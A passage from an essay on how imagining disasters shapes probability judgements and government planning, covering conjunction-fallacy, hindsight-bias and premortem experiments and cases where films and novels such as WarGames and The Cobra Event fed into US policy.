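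If people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, an event that is hard to imagine should seem less likely after they have tried to imagine it. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1985 by telling students that a disease, which the researchers had made up, was spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who struggled to imagine the hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

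This is close to an experimental demonstration of Schelling's remark that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. It also means that a planning exercise can do harm, because officials who try to picture an attack and find it difficult may become more complacent. Ease of imagining is a reasonable guide in ordinary life, where most people can picture a headache because they have had one, but it is a poor guide to events that have never happened.

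People may also treat a small risk as no risk. In a 1993 laboratory experiment described in *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012), many participants bid nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss. Before the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, chemical companies had similarly put the chance of such an accident so low that they ignored it. Someone who rounds a small probability down to zero won't pay for even a cheap precaution, so a scenario that raises the estimate might improve the decision.

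A few experiments have measured what people did after imagining an event. In 1982 Larry Gregory, Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported on householders in Arizona who were visited at home. About 47 per cent of those who imagined enjoying the advantages of cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of those who heard about the advantages. Imagining an event can therefore change behaviour as well as opinion, at least when the event is pleasant, people can bring it about by signing up, and a salesman returns to ask them to.

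None of these procedures makes people more accurate, because imagining a victory by either Ford or Carter made people think it more likely. Researchers at Duke University tried to address this during the Covid-19 pandemic. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes their 2021 finding that people perceived the risks more accurately when they imagined the consequences of an infection and also received the facts. People can use the facts to tell which way to adjust their estimates, and imagining the consequences may persuade them to take the facts seriously.

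### The earthquake and the flood

A further difficulty is that a scenario usually includes a cause as well as an outcome, and including the cause can make the event seem more likely. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 245 students at the University of British Columbia in April 1982. Half of them estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people that year. The second group gave the higher figure, although every flood that fits the second description also fits the first.

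That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year.

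| Outcome in 1983 | Who estimated it | Added cause | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people | Students | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

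The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. The forecasters did no better than the students. They judged the invasion and the suspension together to be more than three times as likely as the suspension.

These answers break the conjunction rule, which is that two things cannot both happen more often than either one happens. To see why, imagine 10,000 possible versions of 1983, with invented numbers. California has a major earthquake in 500 of them, and in 20 of those 500 the earthquake causes a great flood. In the other 9,500 there is no earthquake, but hurricanes, heavy rain and failed dams cause a great flood in 200. Then:

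- chance of an earthquake and a flood: 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 per cent
- chance of a flood from any cause: 220 in 10,000, or 2.2 per cent
- chance of a flood if there is an earthquake: 20 in 500, or 4 per cent

The earthquake scenario is one-eleventh as likely as a flood from any cause. Each further detail removes more cases. If the earthquake must also happen at night, and it does in half of the 20 cases, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent.

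The story is still convincing, perhaps because an earthquake makes a flood more likely. In this example it raises the chance from 2.2 to 4 per cent, the last figure in the list. Someone reading the scenario thinks about how well the earthquake would explain the flood and forgets to ask how likely the earthquake is. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the probability of a flood given an earthquake and do not lower it enough. Detail therefore makes a scenario less probable even as it makes it more plausible, in the sense that each step leads to the next.

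People sometimes judge an event more probable when a second fact is added to it, although the addition can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) found good evidence that this error is more common when the second fact helps to explain the event. They asked 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the second fact was somebody else's age, which did not help to explain the heart attack, only 29 per cent made the error. Students also thought it more likely that a man under investigation had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee. Adding a motive seems to raise the judged probability most when the motive is believable but people would not have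 thought of it unprompted.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the Istanbul experiment, points out that each group of forecasters saw only one of the two statements and had nothing to contrast it with, so reading "a flood" as "a flood without an earthquake" cannot explain their answers.

But that design shows only that the two groups' averages cannot both be right, not which one is wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have been swayed by a good story. Or the others may not have thought of Poland at all and so put the chance of a break in relations too low. That would be a literal failure of imagination, and the forecasters who read the scenario would have had the better estimate of a break in relations, even if they overrated the chance of an invasion. The students' error in Mr F.'s case is clearer, because they had both statements in front of them.

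Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, establishing that an outcome is feasible and setting limits on an estimate, but highly misleading as the main way of judging probability. They also warned that scenarios make a plan seem more likely to succeed than it is. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which make a good story, but it can fail in dozens of ways that each look unlikely.

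The same inconsistency affects what people are willing to pay. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), Johnson, Hershey and colleagues asked some people what they would hypothetically pay for a policy for air travellers that covered death from terrorism, and others what they would pay for one that covered death from any cause. People offered more for the terrorism policy, even though the other policy also covered terrorism. Fox, a researcher on judgement, cites the same study's finding that people would pay more for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering hospitalisation "for any reason". He suggests that the specific words help people recall occasions when somebody needed a hospital.

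"Any disease or accident" describes no causal sequence, so detail can raise a judgement without one. A government's budget may therefore depend on how officials word a danger. Politicians could vote more money to guard against a terrorist poisoning a reservoir than to protect the water from all contamination, and then have nothing to spend when the cause is a leaking farm tank. These purchases were mostly hypothetical, though, and the researchers offer only illustrations from insurance markets as evidence that real buyers behave the same way.

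### Causes left off the list

If mentioning a cause makes people overrate it, they may also forget causes that are left out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes. Their tree for a car that would not start had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine faults and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

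People who saw the whole tree assigned about 8 failures in 100 to "all other problems". The researchers then showed other people a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". If the second group had the same beliefs about cars as the first, it should have assigned about 47 failures in 100 to that category, but it assigned only 14. They spread most of the missing failures across the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

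The fault-tree experiment is probably the best experimental support for the idea that institutions need to imagine dangers, because it shows that people hardly notice when a list is incomplete. Even the mechanics, who knew that ignitions fail, did not fully make up for the missing branches. NORAD's planners worked with something like an incomplete tree when they designed exercises around aircraft arriving from overseas. Even if every scenario was realistic, the exercises would have given them little reason to think about a flight from Boston.

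Adding branches can also distort probability estimates, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found when he ran scenario exercises with political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking them about the futures of countries such as Canada and having them break broad possibilities into more specific ones. The experts found something to believe in each scenario and raised its probability without lowering the others enough to compensate, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among experts with flexible, eclectic views, who were good at seeing how almost anything might happen and had been the better forecasters in his other tests.

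Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert first gives Canada an 80 per cent chance of staying united and a 20 per cent chance of breaking up. After considering four routes to a break-up, she gives each of them 15 per cent and unity 70 per cent, for a total of 130 per cent. An official who reads only the part about break-up will see a 60 per cent chance, three times her first estimate. Dividing each figure by 1.3 restores a total of 100, and Mandel's analysts became more accurate after a correction of this kind. But the corrected chance of a break-up is still about 46 per cent, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether she learned something from the scenarios or was merely impressed by them.

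Given the results from Fischhoff's fault tree and Tetlock's exercises, a planner can use scenarios to fill in the branches of the tree, but should estimate the probabilities in a separate step, using past frequencies where they exist, and check that they add up. The four steps that the 9/11 commissioners described avoid part of the problem, because a red team can work out that a hijacker needs flying lessons without estimating the probability of a hijacking.

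### Judging after the event

Investigators have the opposite problem, because they already know what happened. In 1975, Fischhoff measured how this knowledge affects judgments of likelihood. He gave students short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Others also read that one of the outcomes had occurred, and he varied which one. All the students estimated how likely each outcome had been.

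Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while those who read that the British had won put it above one in two. Reading that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability whether the outcome was likely or unlikely, and even when the report was false. It also changed which facts in the account the students considered relevant.

In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or as other students who did not know it had answered. Their estimates were still too high. An investigator who sincerely tries to ignore the outcome will therefore probably fail and not notice. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, lists eight related effects that psychologists have named. In Bernstein's view, they all involve the difficulty of setting aside what one knows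 to reason like somebody who does not know it.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found the bias in people's memories too. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Some time after the visits, the students tried to recall their estimates. They generally remembered higher figures than they had given for events they believed had happened and, to a lesser extent, lower figures for events they believed had not. They seldom thought anything had surprised them. Officials who testify to an inquiry may misremember their expectations in the same way, which is one reason to prefer documents written at the time.

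The bias is well established. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers that mention it, on subjects that include terrorist attacks. This research supports the complaint that hindsight influenced the verdict on 9/11. A shift in estimated probability from about one in three to somewhat more than one in two could make a reasonable judgement look careless. But it would not change whether a memo existed, and an investigator can still establish who read it and when.

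The usual advice is to think of other ways events could have turned out. In experiments, this helps when people have to produce only a few alternatives. When asked for a long list, people find the task hard, conclude that there cannot have been many alternatives, and become more convinced that the actual outcome was inevitable. The students who had trouble imagining an inflamed liver made a similar mistake, treating their own difficulty as evidence about the world.

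### Premortems

A premortem tries to use the certainty that comes with hindsight. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article. The project leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including any they would normally keep quiet about out of politeness or because of office politics. They read out their reasons one at a time, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

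In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The man did not have to imagine the problem, because he already knew about the laptops, but the premortem made it acceptable to raise it. Premortems may therefore help with known warnings that don't reach the right people at least as much as with dangers that nobody has conceived of.

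In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. Advocates often claim, based on this figure, that premortems make people 30 per cent better at foreseeing problems. Collins, in *The premortem*, compares the result with Klein's account of it. Klein wrote that people became 30 per cent better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome if they imagined that it had already happened. The study does not support that claim, because it did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

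Later researchers have examined the quality of the results. In an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes in detail, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used.

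The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel judged both creative and plausible, proposed better changes to the plan, and identified more of the unexpected problems that the real project ran into. This is by far the best evidence for premortems, because the researchers could compare the teams' ideas with what happened. But 101 people in teams of that size make only about 20 teams, or ten for each technique, and all of them worked on the same torpedo.

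Premortems also change how confident people feel. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a university lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, assuming that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. Their confidence then recovered most after they thought of solutions. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment could not test whether these changes in confidence were justified.

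*Problems with Premortems*, a 2021 research poster by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports the least encouraging results. It covers three experiments and a pilot in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some participants imagined doing badly and gave reasons, while others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise. Those who imagined failure became less overconfident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they were no more likely to take opportunities to improve their results, for instance by doing some research.

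These experiments tested fantasy football players, who have no colleagues, so they leave out what may be the chief benefit of a premortem, which is hearing what other people in the organization know. Still, if an agency's staff imagine a disaster and blame it on a devious enemy or a freak wave, the agency has an excuse in advance and no reason to fix its own procedures.

Real teams can also imagine a failure in detail and still keep the plan that would cause it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports on ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project to make a computer game. On average, they identified 17.8 reasons why a project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, but few teams made their games simpler. There was no comparison group, so the premortems may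 have had benefits that the researchers could not detect. However, the teams had certainly understood the danger, and they could have reduced it by cutting levels, which costs far less than building a sea wall.

### Films and "killer robots"

The experiments so far used short descriptions written by the researchers. Novels and films are longer and more absorbing, and people choose them for entertainment, so their effects could be quite different. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons complain that such language uses science fiction to frighten the public.

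The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested both sides' assumption that this works in an experiment published in 2018. According to their article in Good Authority, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". They asked half the sample first about the science fiction films and series they had seen and then about the weapons, and reversed the order for the other half. Neither the phrase nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the phrase made no difference to support for a ban.

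People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly still if they were asked about films first. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. Young and Carpenter could not control what people had watched over the previous 20 years, and someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy films in which they run amok. The effect of question order does come from random assignment, though only within a small group of enthusiasts. Surveys have since found that science fiction viewing predicts attitudes to artificial intelligence and gene editing, but these findings are also only correlations.

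The experiment found no general effect, but with 500 people in each half of the sample, it could easily have missed a difference of less than about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question. It is good evidence against a large effect from a label or a brief reminder. It provides little evidence about the effect of watching a frightening film for the first time, because any influence the films had came before the experiment.

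*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments that test the effect of stories more directly. Dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It did not reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, although many commentators had expected it to. Because a story can change some opinions and not other related ones, someone who writes a novel to warn about a particular danger cannot count on readers drawing the intended lesson.

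### From one person's estimate to an agency's decision

Nearly all these participants worked alone for less than an hour and then gave a number. In the example of the flooded power station, the experiments help explain why the designers never thought of the river and why the directors found the flood far-fetched. They show that people overlook dangers missing from a list, and that how easily people can picture an event affects how likely they think it is. The experiments cannot show how a memo gets lost, because the experimenter gives the scenario directly to the person who judges it. Participants also do not have to pay for a flood wall or persuade a minister, and nobody's career suffers if the warning turns out to be false.

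Institutions may correct individuals' errors or make them worse. A planning office can require forecasters to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent, which Tetlock's experts did not do unprompted. It can also choose scenarios that suit its budget, and people's tendency to overestimate the probability of a detailed story will then strengthen the case for what the office already wanted to buy.

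Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility in South Carolina, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects. Their report, from EFCOG, an association of such contractors, concludes that the technique greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. The projects were real, but there was no control group, and the reviewers were judging a practice their own organisation had adopted.

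A proper experiment on disasters would be very difficult because they are rare. Suppose that 200 similar agencies each have a 2 per cent chance of a disaster every year, and that a researcher persuades half of them, chosen at random, to hold regular scenario exercises. Even if the exercises worked extremely well and halved the risk, the researcher would expect about 20 disasters over ten years in the agencies without exercises and ten in the others, and that difference could still be due to chance. No country has 200 similar air-defence commands, and few researchers could keep such an experiment going for a decade.

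## Novels, films and hired writers as a source of government warning

Researchers cannot run a long controlled trial of fiction's influence on air-defence commands, but presidents have watched films and read novels about disasters and then signed orders on the same subject. In some of these cases, diaries, drafts and dated memos survive, so one can compare what the president had seen with what his officials were already doing. These documented cases are better evidence than Richard Clarke's recollection, years later, that Tom Clancy's thrillers had alerted him to attacks from the air. Young and Carpenter's survey experiment found that reminding people of films had no general effect on their opinions, but a president, unlike most viewers, can ask a general whether the plot is realistic.

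### A teenager dials into NORAD

In *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into a computer at NORAD, the air-defence command, and nearly starts the Third World War. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Ronald Reagan watched it the next night at Camp David. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs what happened next from interviews and papers in Reagan's library. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He described the plot in detail while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of computers and telecommunications.

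Vessey could answer within a week because other people had thought about the problem for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had written that once many users could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could search it and take secret files. Hardly anyone acted on this. Vessey gave the president's question to Donald Latham, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham was an old friend of Ware's and knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that those countries could someday do the same to the United States.

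Ware had helped with the film. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted their plot because they assumed that the military kept its computers off public telephone lines. They asked Ware, who had helped to design the software for NORAD's real computer. He told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open. Ware's warning thus took 16 years to reach the president, through the screenwriters' film, and the president then passed it to one of Ware's friends.

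The surviving documents suggest that the film played a smaller part, though not a negligible one. On 7 September 1983 a CIA official circulated an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a note explaining that a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite an existing 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan asked his question, and worked from a draft that the NSA had prepared. Neither the note nor the draft mentions *WarGames*. The new version gave the NSA a larger role, which the official called controversial.

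The official also remarked that including computers significantly changed the directive's scope. One would expect that change if the president's question had reached the group, but the group had another reason to make it. Reagan gave that reason in the signed version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which says that the distinction between telecommunications and computers was disappearing. A House subcommittee had also called for stronger policy on computer security in a report of April 1984, cited in 1985 testimony from the GAO, Congress's auditor. The film probably hastened the directive and gave it a powerful sponsor, but some directive might well have come anyway.

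In his directive, Reagan told officials to begin with computers connected to telecommunications systems, the weakness shown in the film. The directive then met opposition over who should be in charge, a question on which the film gave no guidance. Kaplan writes that it gave the NSA responsibility for every computer network in the country, including private ones. Under the signed text, which is milder, the government was to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private owners. Even so, Representative Jack Brooks of Texas did not want a spy agency involved with Americans' computers, and he got a law passed that overrode the directive. Members of Congress had by then watched clips of *WarGames* at their own hearings, and New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* also connects the film with the federal law against hacking.

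### "Greatly depressed"

Four months after *WarGames*, Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans saw the film when ABC broadcast it on 20 November.

Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan did change his tone in a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. But the diary entry that records his depression gives little sign of a reversal. He concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", which he could have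 written before he saw the film. Gizmodo argues from this entry and a later one that Reagan thought the film supported his existing policy.

Other events that autumn could have changed Reagan's mind without the ABC film. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. In early November Able Archer, a NATO exercise in releasing nuclear weapons, alarmed some Soviet commanders. According to the schedule note that accompanies Reagan's diary for 18 November, Vessey and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, briefed him that day. The briefing covered the plan for nuclear war, and Reagan recalled in his memoirs that parts of it resembled the film. This suggests that the film had a more modest effect than Craig describes, and that seeing a burnt-out Kansas may have helped Reagan picture what the generals' charts meant.

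*The Day After* is good evidence that a film can upset a president, but weak evidence that it can change what he does. Nobody has produced an order that Reagan gave because of the film, and nobody can separate its effect on him from the effects of the airliner, the exercise and the briefing. With *WarGames*, there is at least a question that Reagan asked, an official who had to answer it and a directive on the same subject.

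### An implausible virus and a useful stockpile

Bill Clinton told two reporters that Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) had influenced him. In the novel, a deranged scientist tests an engineered virus in New York and Washington. The virus combines traits of smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus, and its victims gnaw off their lips and fingers. According to Crowley's *Germs*, a review of a book about biological weapons, a molecular biologist urged Clinton to read the novel at a weekend gathering in 1997, and it frightened him badly. He began urging other people to read it.

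In May 1998 Clinton announced a strategy for protecting civilians from biological weapons. In its fact sheet, the White House (1998) put first identifying germs quickly and improving public health surveillance so that doctors could raise the alarm sooner. The administration asked Congress for about $300 million to stockpile antibiotics, speed up vaccine research and train local officials. Clarke, who coordinated the programme, wrote that it would almost triple the health department's research in the field over two years.

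The novel was one influence among many. Clinton (1999), in *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, said that Preston's sources had seemed fairly credible to him, and that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong". He spent longer on other reasons, including the World Trade Center bombing, the poison gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the size of the old Soviet weapons programmes, and a long briefing from a group of experts the year before. He added that his national security adviser had teased him that same day for having raised the subject six years earlier, when nobody around him had thought about it, which would mean his interest was older than the book. The Los Angeles Times (2000) called the Tokyo attack of 1995, which killed 12 people, the most powerful catalyst for the new policy.

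Critics nevertheless objected to a thriller influencing government spending. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) quoted C. J. Peters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a leading expert on dangerous viruses, on whether Preston's virus was plausible: "No way in hell it would work." The Japanese cult behind the Tokyo gas attack had tried at least nine attacks with anthrax or botulism, and all of them failed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) also traced the administration's fears to the novel. Some official exaggerations did not come from Preston. William Cohen, the defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Government experts later calculated that he had exaggerated by a factor of 100.

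Peters was probably right about the virus, but the administration had chosen precautions that did not depend on the story's details. Antibiotics and disease surveillance are useful against ordinary anthrax, which somebody posted to journalists and two senators in the autumn of 2001, killing five people. Health officials used the new stockpile to treat those who might have been exposed. A far-fetched story had helped to justify a precaution that worked against a much simpler attack.

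MIT Technology Review made the stronger objection that the money could have saved more lives elsewhere. Tuberculosis killed three million people in 1997 and malaria perhaps 2.7 million, while Peters's rough estimate for Ebola, Lassa and similar viruses was 6,000 a year. These figures do not settle the matter, because past deaths are a poor guide to a weapon that nobody has used yet. But a health minister would want to see them too, and would not learn them from the novel.

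Clinton was more careful about probability than his critics suggested. He told the reporters that people shouldn't worry much about an attack on any given American community in the very near term, but that some group was highly likely to attempt or threaten one somewhere within a few years. He also said he would be the happiest man on earth if people called him a kook in 20 years because nothing had happened. No evidence could count against that answer, because if nothing had happened, nobody could have told whether the precautions had worked or had never been needed.

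### The Entity and Biden's AI order

The most recent of these stories has the least evidence behind it. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence that required the leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. It also told officials to draw up testing standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

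Reed's remark implies that Biden was worried beforehand, and the dates support that. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. Nine days later, the White House announced in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the administration was already developing an executive order. Biden and his vice president had met the heads of four AI companies in May, and he questioned researchers in San Francisco in June. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and unions and civil rights groups were pressing for rules on harms such as biased software.

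The contents of the order also suggest other influences. Boak and O'Brien write that labels and watermarks were given priority because of fake images and voices. Biden had seen false pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could imitate a person's voice from three seconds of speech. The rule on sharing safety tests is more relevant to something like the Entity, but the companies had already agreed in July to test their models before release and to share information about the risks. The film may have strengthened Biden's resolve, but nobody has identified a clause that he added because of it.

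President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda that he cancelled together in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), without giving a reason specific to AI. Any warning that works by alarming one powerful person has this weakness, because a successor who doesn't share the concern can undo the response. Clinton's stockpile outlasted him because Congress paid for it and officials had bought the drugs.

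### Screenwriters at a marina

Reagan, Clinton and Biden all had advisers who already knew about the danger. A government that recruits writers hopes to learn about dangers its own staff have missed, which is harder. The CIA's Red Cell tries to find such dangers using intelligence officers, while the US Army sought help from Hollywood.

In August 1999 the Army had given the University of Southern California a five-year contract to create the Institute for Creative Technologies, where film-makers, game designers and computer scientists worked on simulations for training soldiers. The trade paper Variety reported on 8 October 2001 that the Army had asked a group there to think up terrorist attacks. According to *U.S. Army turns to Hollywood for theories*, which relays the story, the group was to brainstorm targets and schemes in the United States and offer solutions. E! Online adds that Brigadier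 General Kenneth Bergquist assembled the group and that it met twice by teleconference with officials at the Pentagon.

The participants reportedly included Steven de Souza, co-writer of *Die Hard*, and the directors Joseph Zito (*Delta Force One*) and Randal Kleiser (*Grease*). The Nation's *Lights! Cameras! Attack! Hollywood Enlists* adds John Milius, co-writer of *Apocalypse Now*, and describes writers and producers volunteering in large numbers to guess the terrorists' next move. One of them recalled that they also enjoyed hearing one another's pitches.

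The institute gave a different account at the time. In ABC News' *Government Consults Brains Behind Die Hard, MacGyver*, the institute's spokeswoman, Linda Dorf, says the meeting "was not a reaction to the recent events" and was part of its continuing work with the Army. That is hard to reconcile with later statements. The Army's chief scientist, Michael Andrews, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that one of the institute's finest hours had come after the attacks. TheWrap's *Inside the Pentagon's Secret Post-9/11 Summit With Hollywood A-Listers*, a much later article based partly on an interview with James Korris, the institute's creative director at the time of the meeting, describes a session plainly about terrorism. Most likely, the Army used an existing arrangement for a new purpose and did not want to discuss it.

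Secrecy makes the results impossible to judge. When The Independent asked what advice the film-makers had given, nobody involved would say. Miami New Times interviewed a man at the institute after the Variety story but could not print his name, because Army officials had strongly suggested that the staff follow military protocol with the press. The secrecy may have been justified, since attackers could also use a list of promising targets. But no public document connects the sessions with any change in policy, equipment or training. James Der Derian, who had written a book about the links between the military and the entertainment industry, suspected that Hollywood's reward was access to "whiz-bang technologies".

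### Novelists on the payroll, and novels as data

Other governments, and other parts of the American one, have since tried more organised versions of the same idea.

| Programme | Sponsor and dates | What the participants did | Known output and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions at the University of Southern California | US Army, autumn 2001 | Screenwriters and directors proposed attacks and remedies | Nothing published; no known use |
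| SIGMA | US Department of Homeland Security, 2007 | Science fiction writers advised officials at conferences | Talks and discussions; no known measure |
| Cassandra | German defence ministry, until 2020 | Literary scholars looked for signs of conflict in novels and their reception | Trial forecasts; the ministry did not continue the project |
| Red Team Défense | French defence ministry, 2019 to 2023 | Writers and artists invented conflicts set between 2030 and 2060 | Published scenarios and some secret ones; use largely undisclosed |
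| *Stories from Tomorrow* | UK Ministry of Defence, 2023 | P. W. Singer and August Cole wrote eight short stories | A free collection for staff and the public |

Arlan Andrews founded SIGMA, a group of science fiction writers, in 1992 after working in the White House science office. Many of its members have scientific or engineering training. In May 2007 the Department of Homeland Security invited several of them, including Larry Niven, Jerry Pournelle and Greg Bear, to a conference in Washington to talk about future threats and technology. The writers charged only for their expenses. A spokesman told USA Today that the department needed to look everywhere for ideas.

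The German project instead used novels already written for other reasons. Jürgen Wertheimer, a professor of comparative literature at the University of Tübingen, thought that writers often notice hatred growing between groups before diplomats do. His team paid less attention to a book's plot than to what happened after publication, and gave it points for things like censorship, prizes and scandals, on the theory that a state preparing its people for a conflict will reward some stories and suppress others. These are indicators in the 9/11 Commission's sense, and officials could monitor them without anyone having to imagine a particular war.

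Wertheimer's supporters point out that his team had drawn attention to the Caucasus before Azerbaijan and Armenia went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. But the two countries had been in conflict over the territory since the late 1980s and had fought there as recently as 2016, so an analyst might have named the region without reading any Azerbaijani novels. Judging the method would require the scores for all the countries the team examined, including any that scored highly and stayed at peace. The Guardian reported in 2021 that the ministry had not continued the project.

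France's programme was larger and better organised. The ministry's innovation agency announced it in 2019, and Université PSL in Paris ran it. About ten novelists, other writers and illustrators worked with scientists to invent conflicts, and military officers then worked out how France might respond. Despite its name, the team mostly did not play a known adversary. In one scenario, people displaced by climate change form a pirate nation at sea. In another, communities have retreated into digital worlds with different versions of reality, so they no longer agree on what is happening during an emergency. The ministry kept some scenarios secret, and the programme ended in June 2023.

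These scenarios are set so far in the future that nobody can check them yet, and that distance also makes them less useful as warnings. An official in 2023 could hardly use a scenario about a pirate nation in the 2040s to tell a border guard what to look for. The scenarios are better suited to decisions that last for decades, such as what kind of ship to build, because a navy that orders an aircraft carrier is already making assumptions about 2060.

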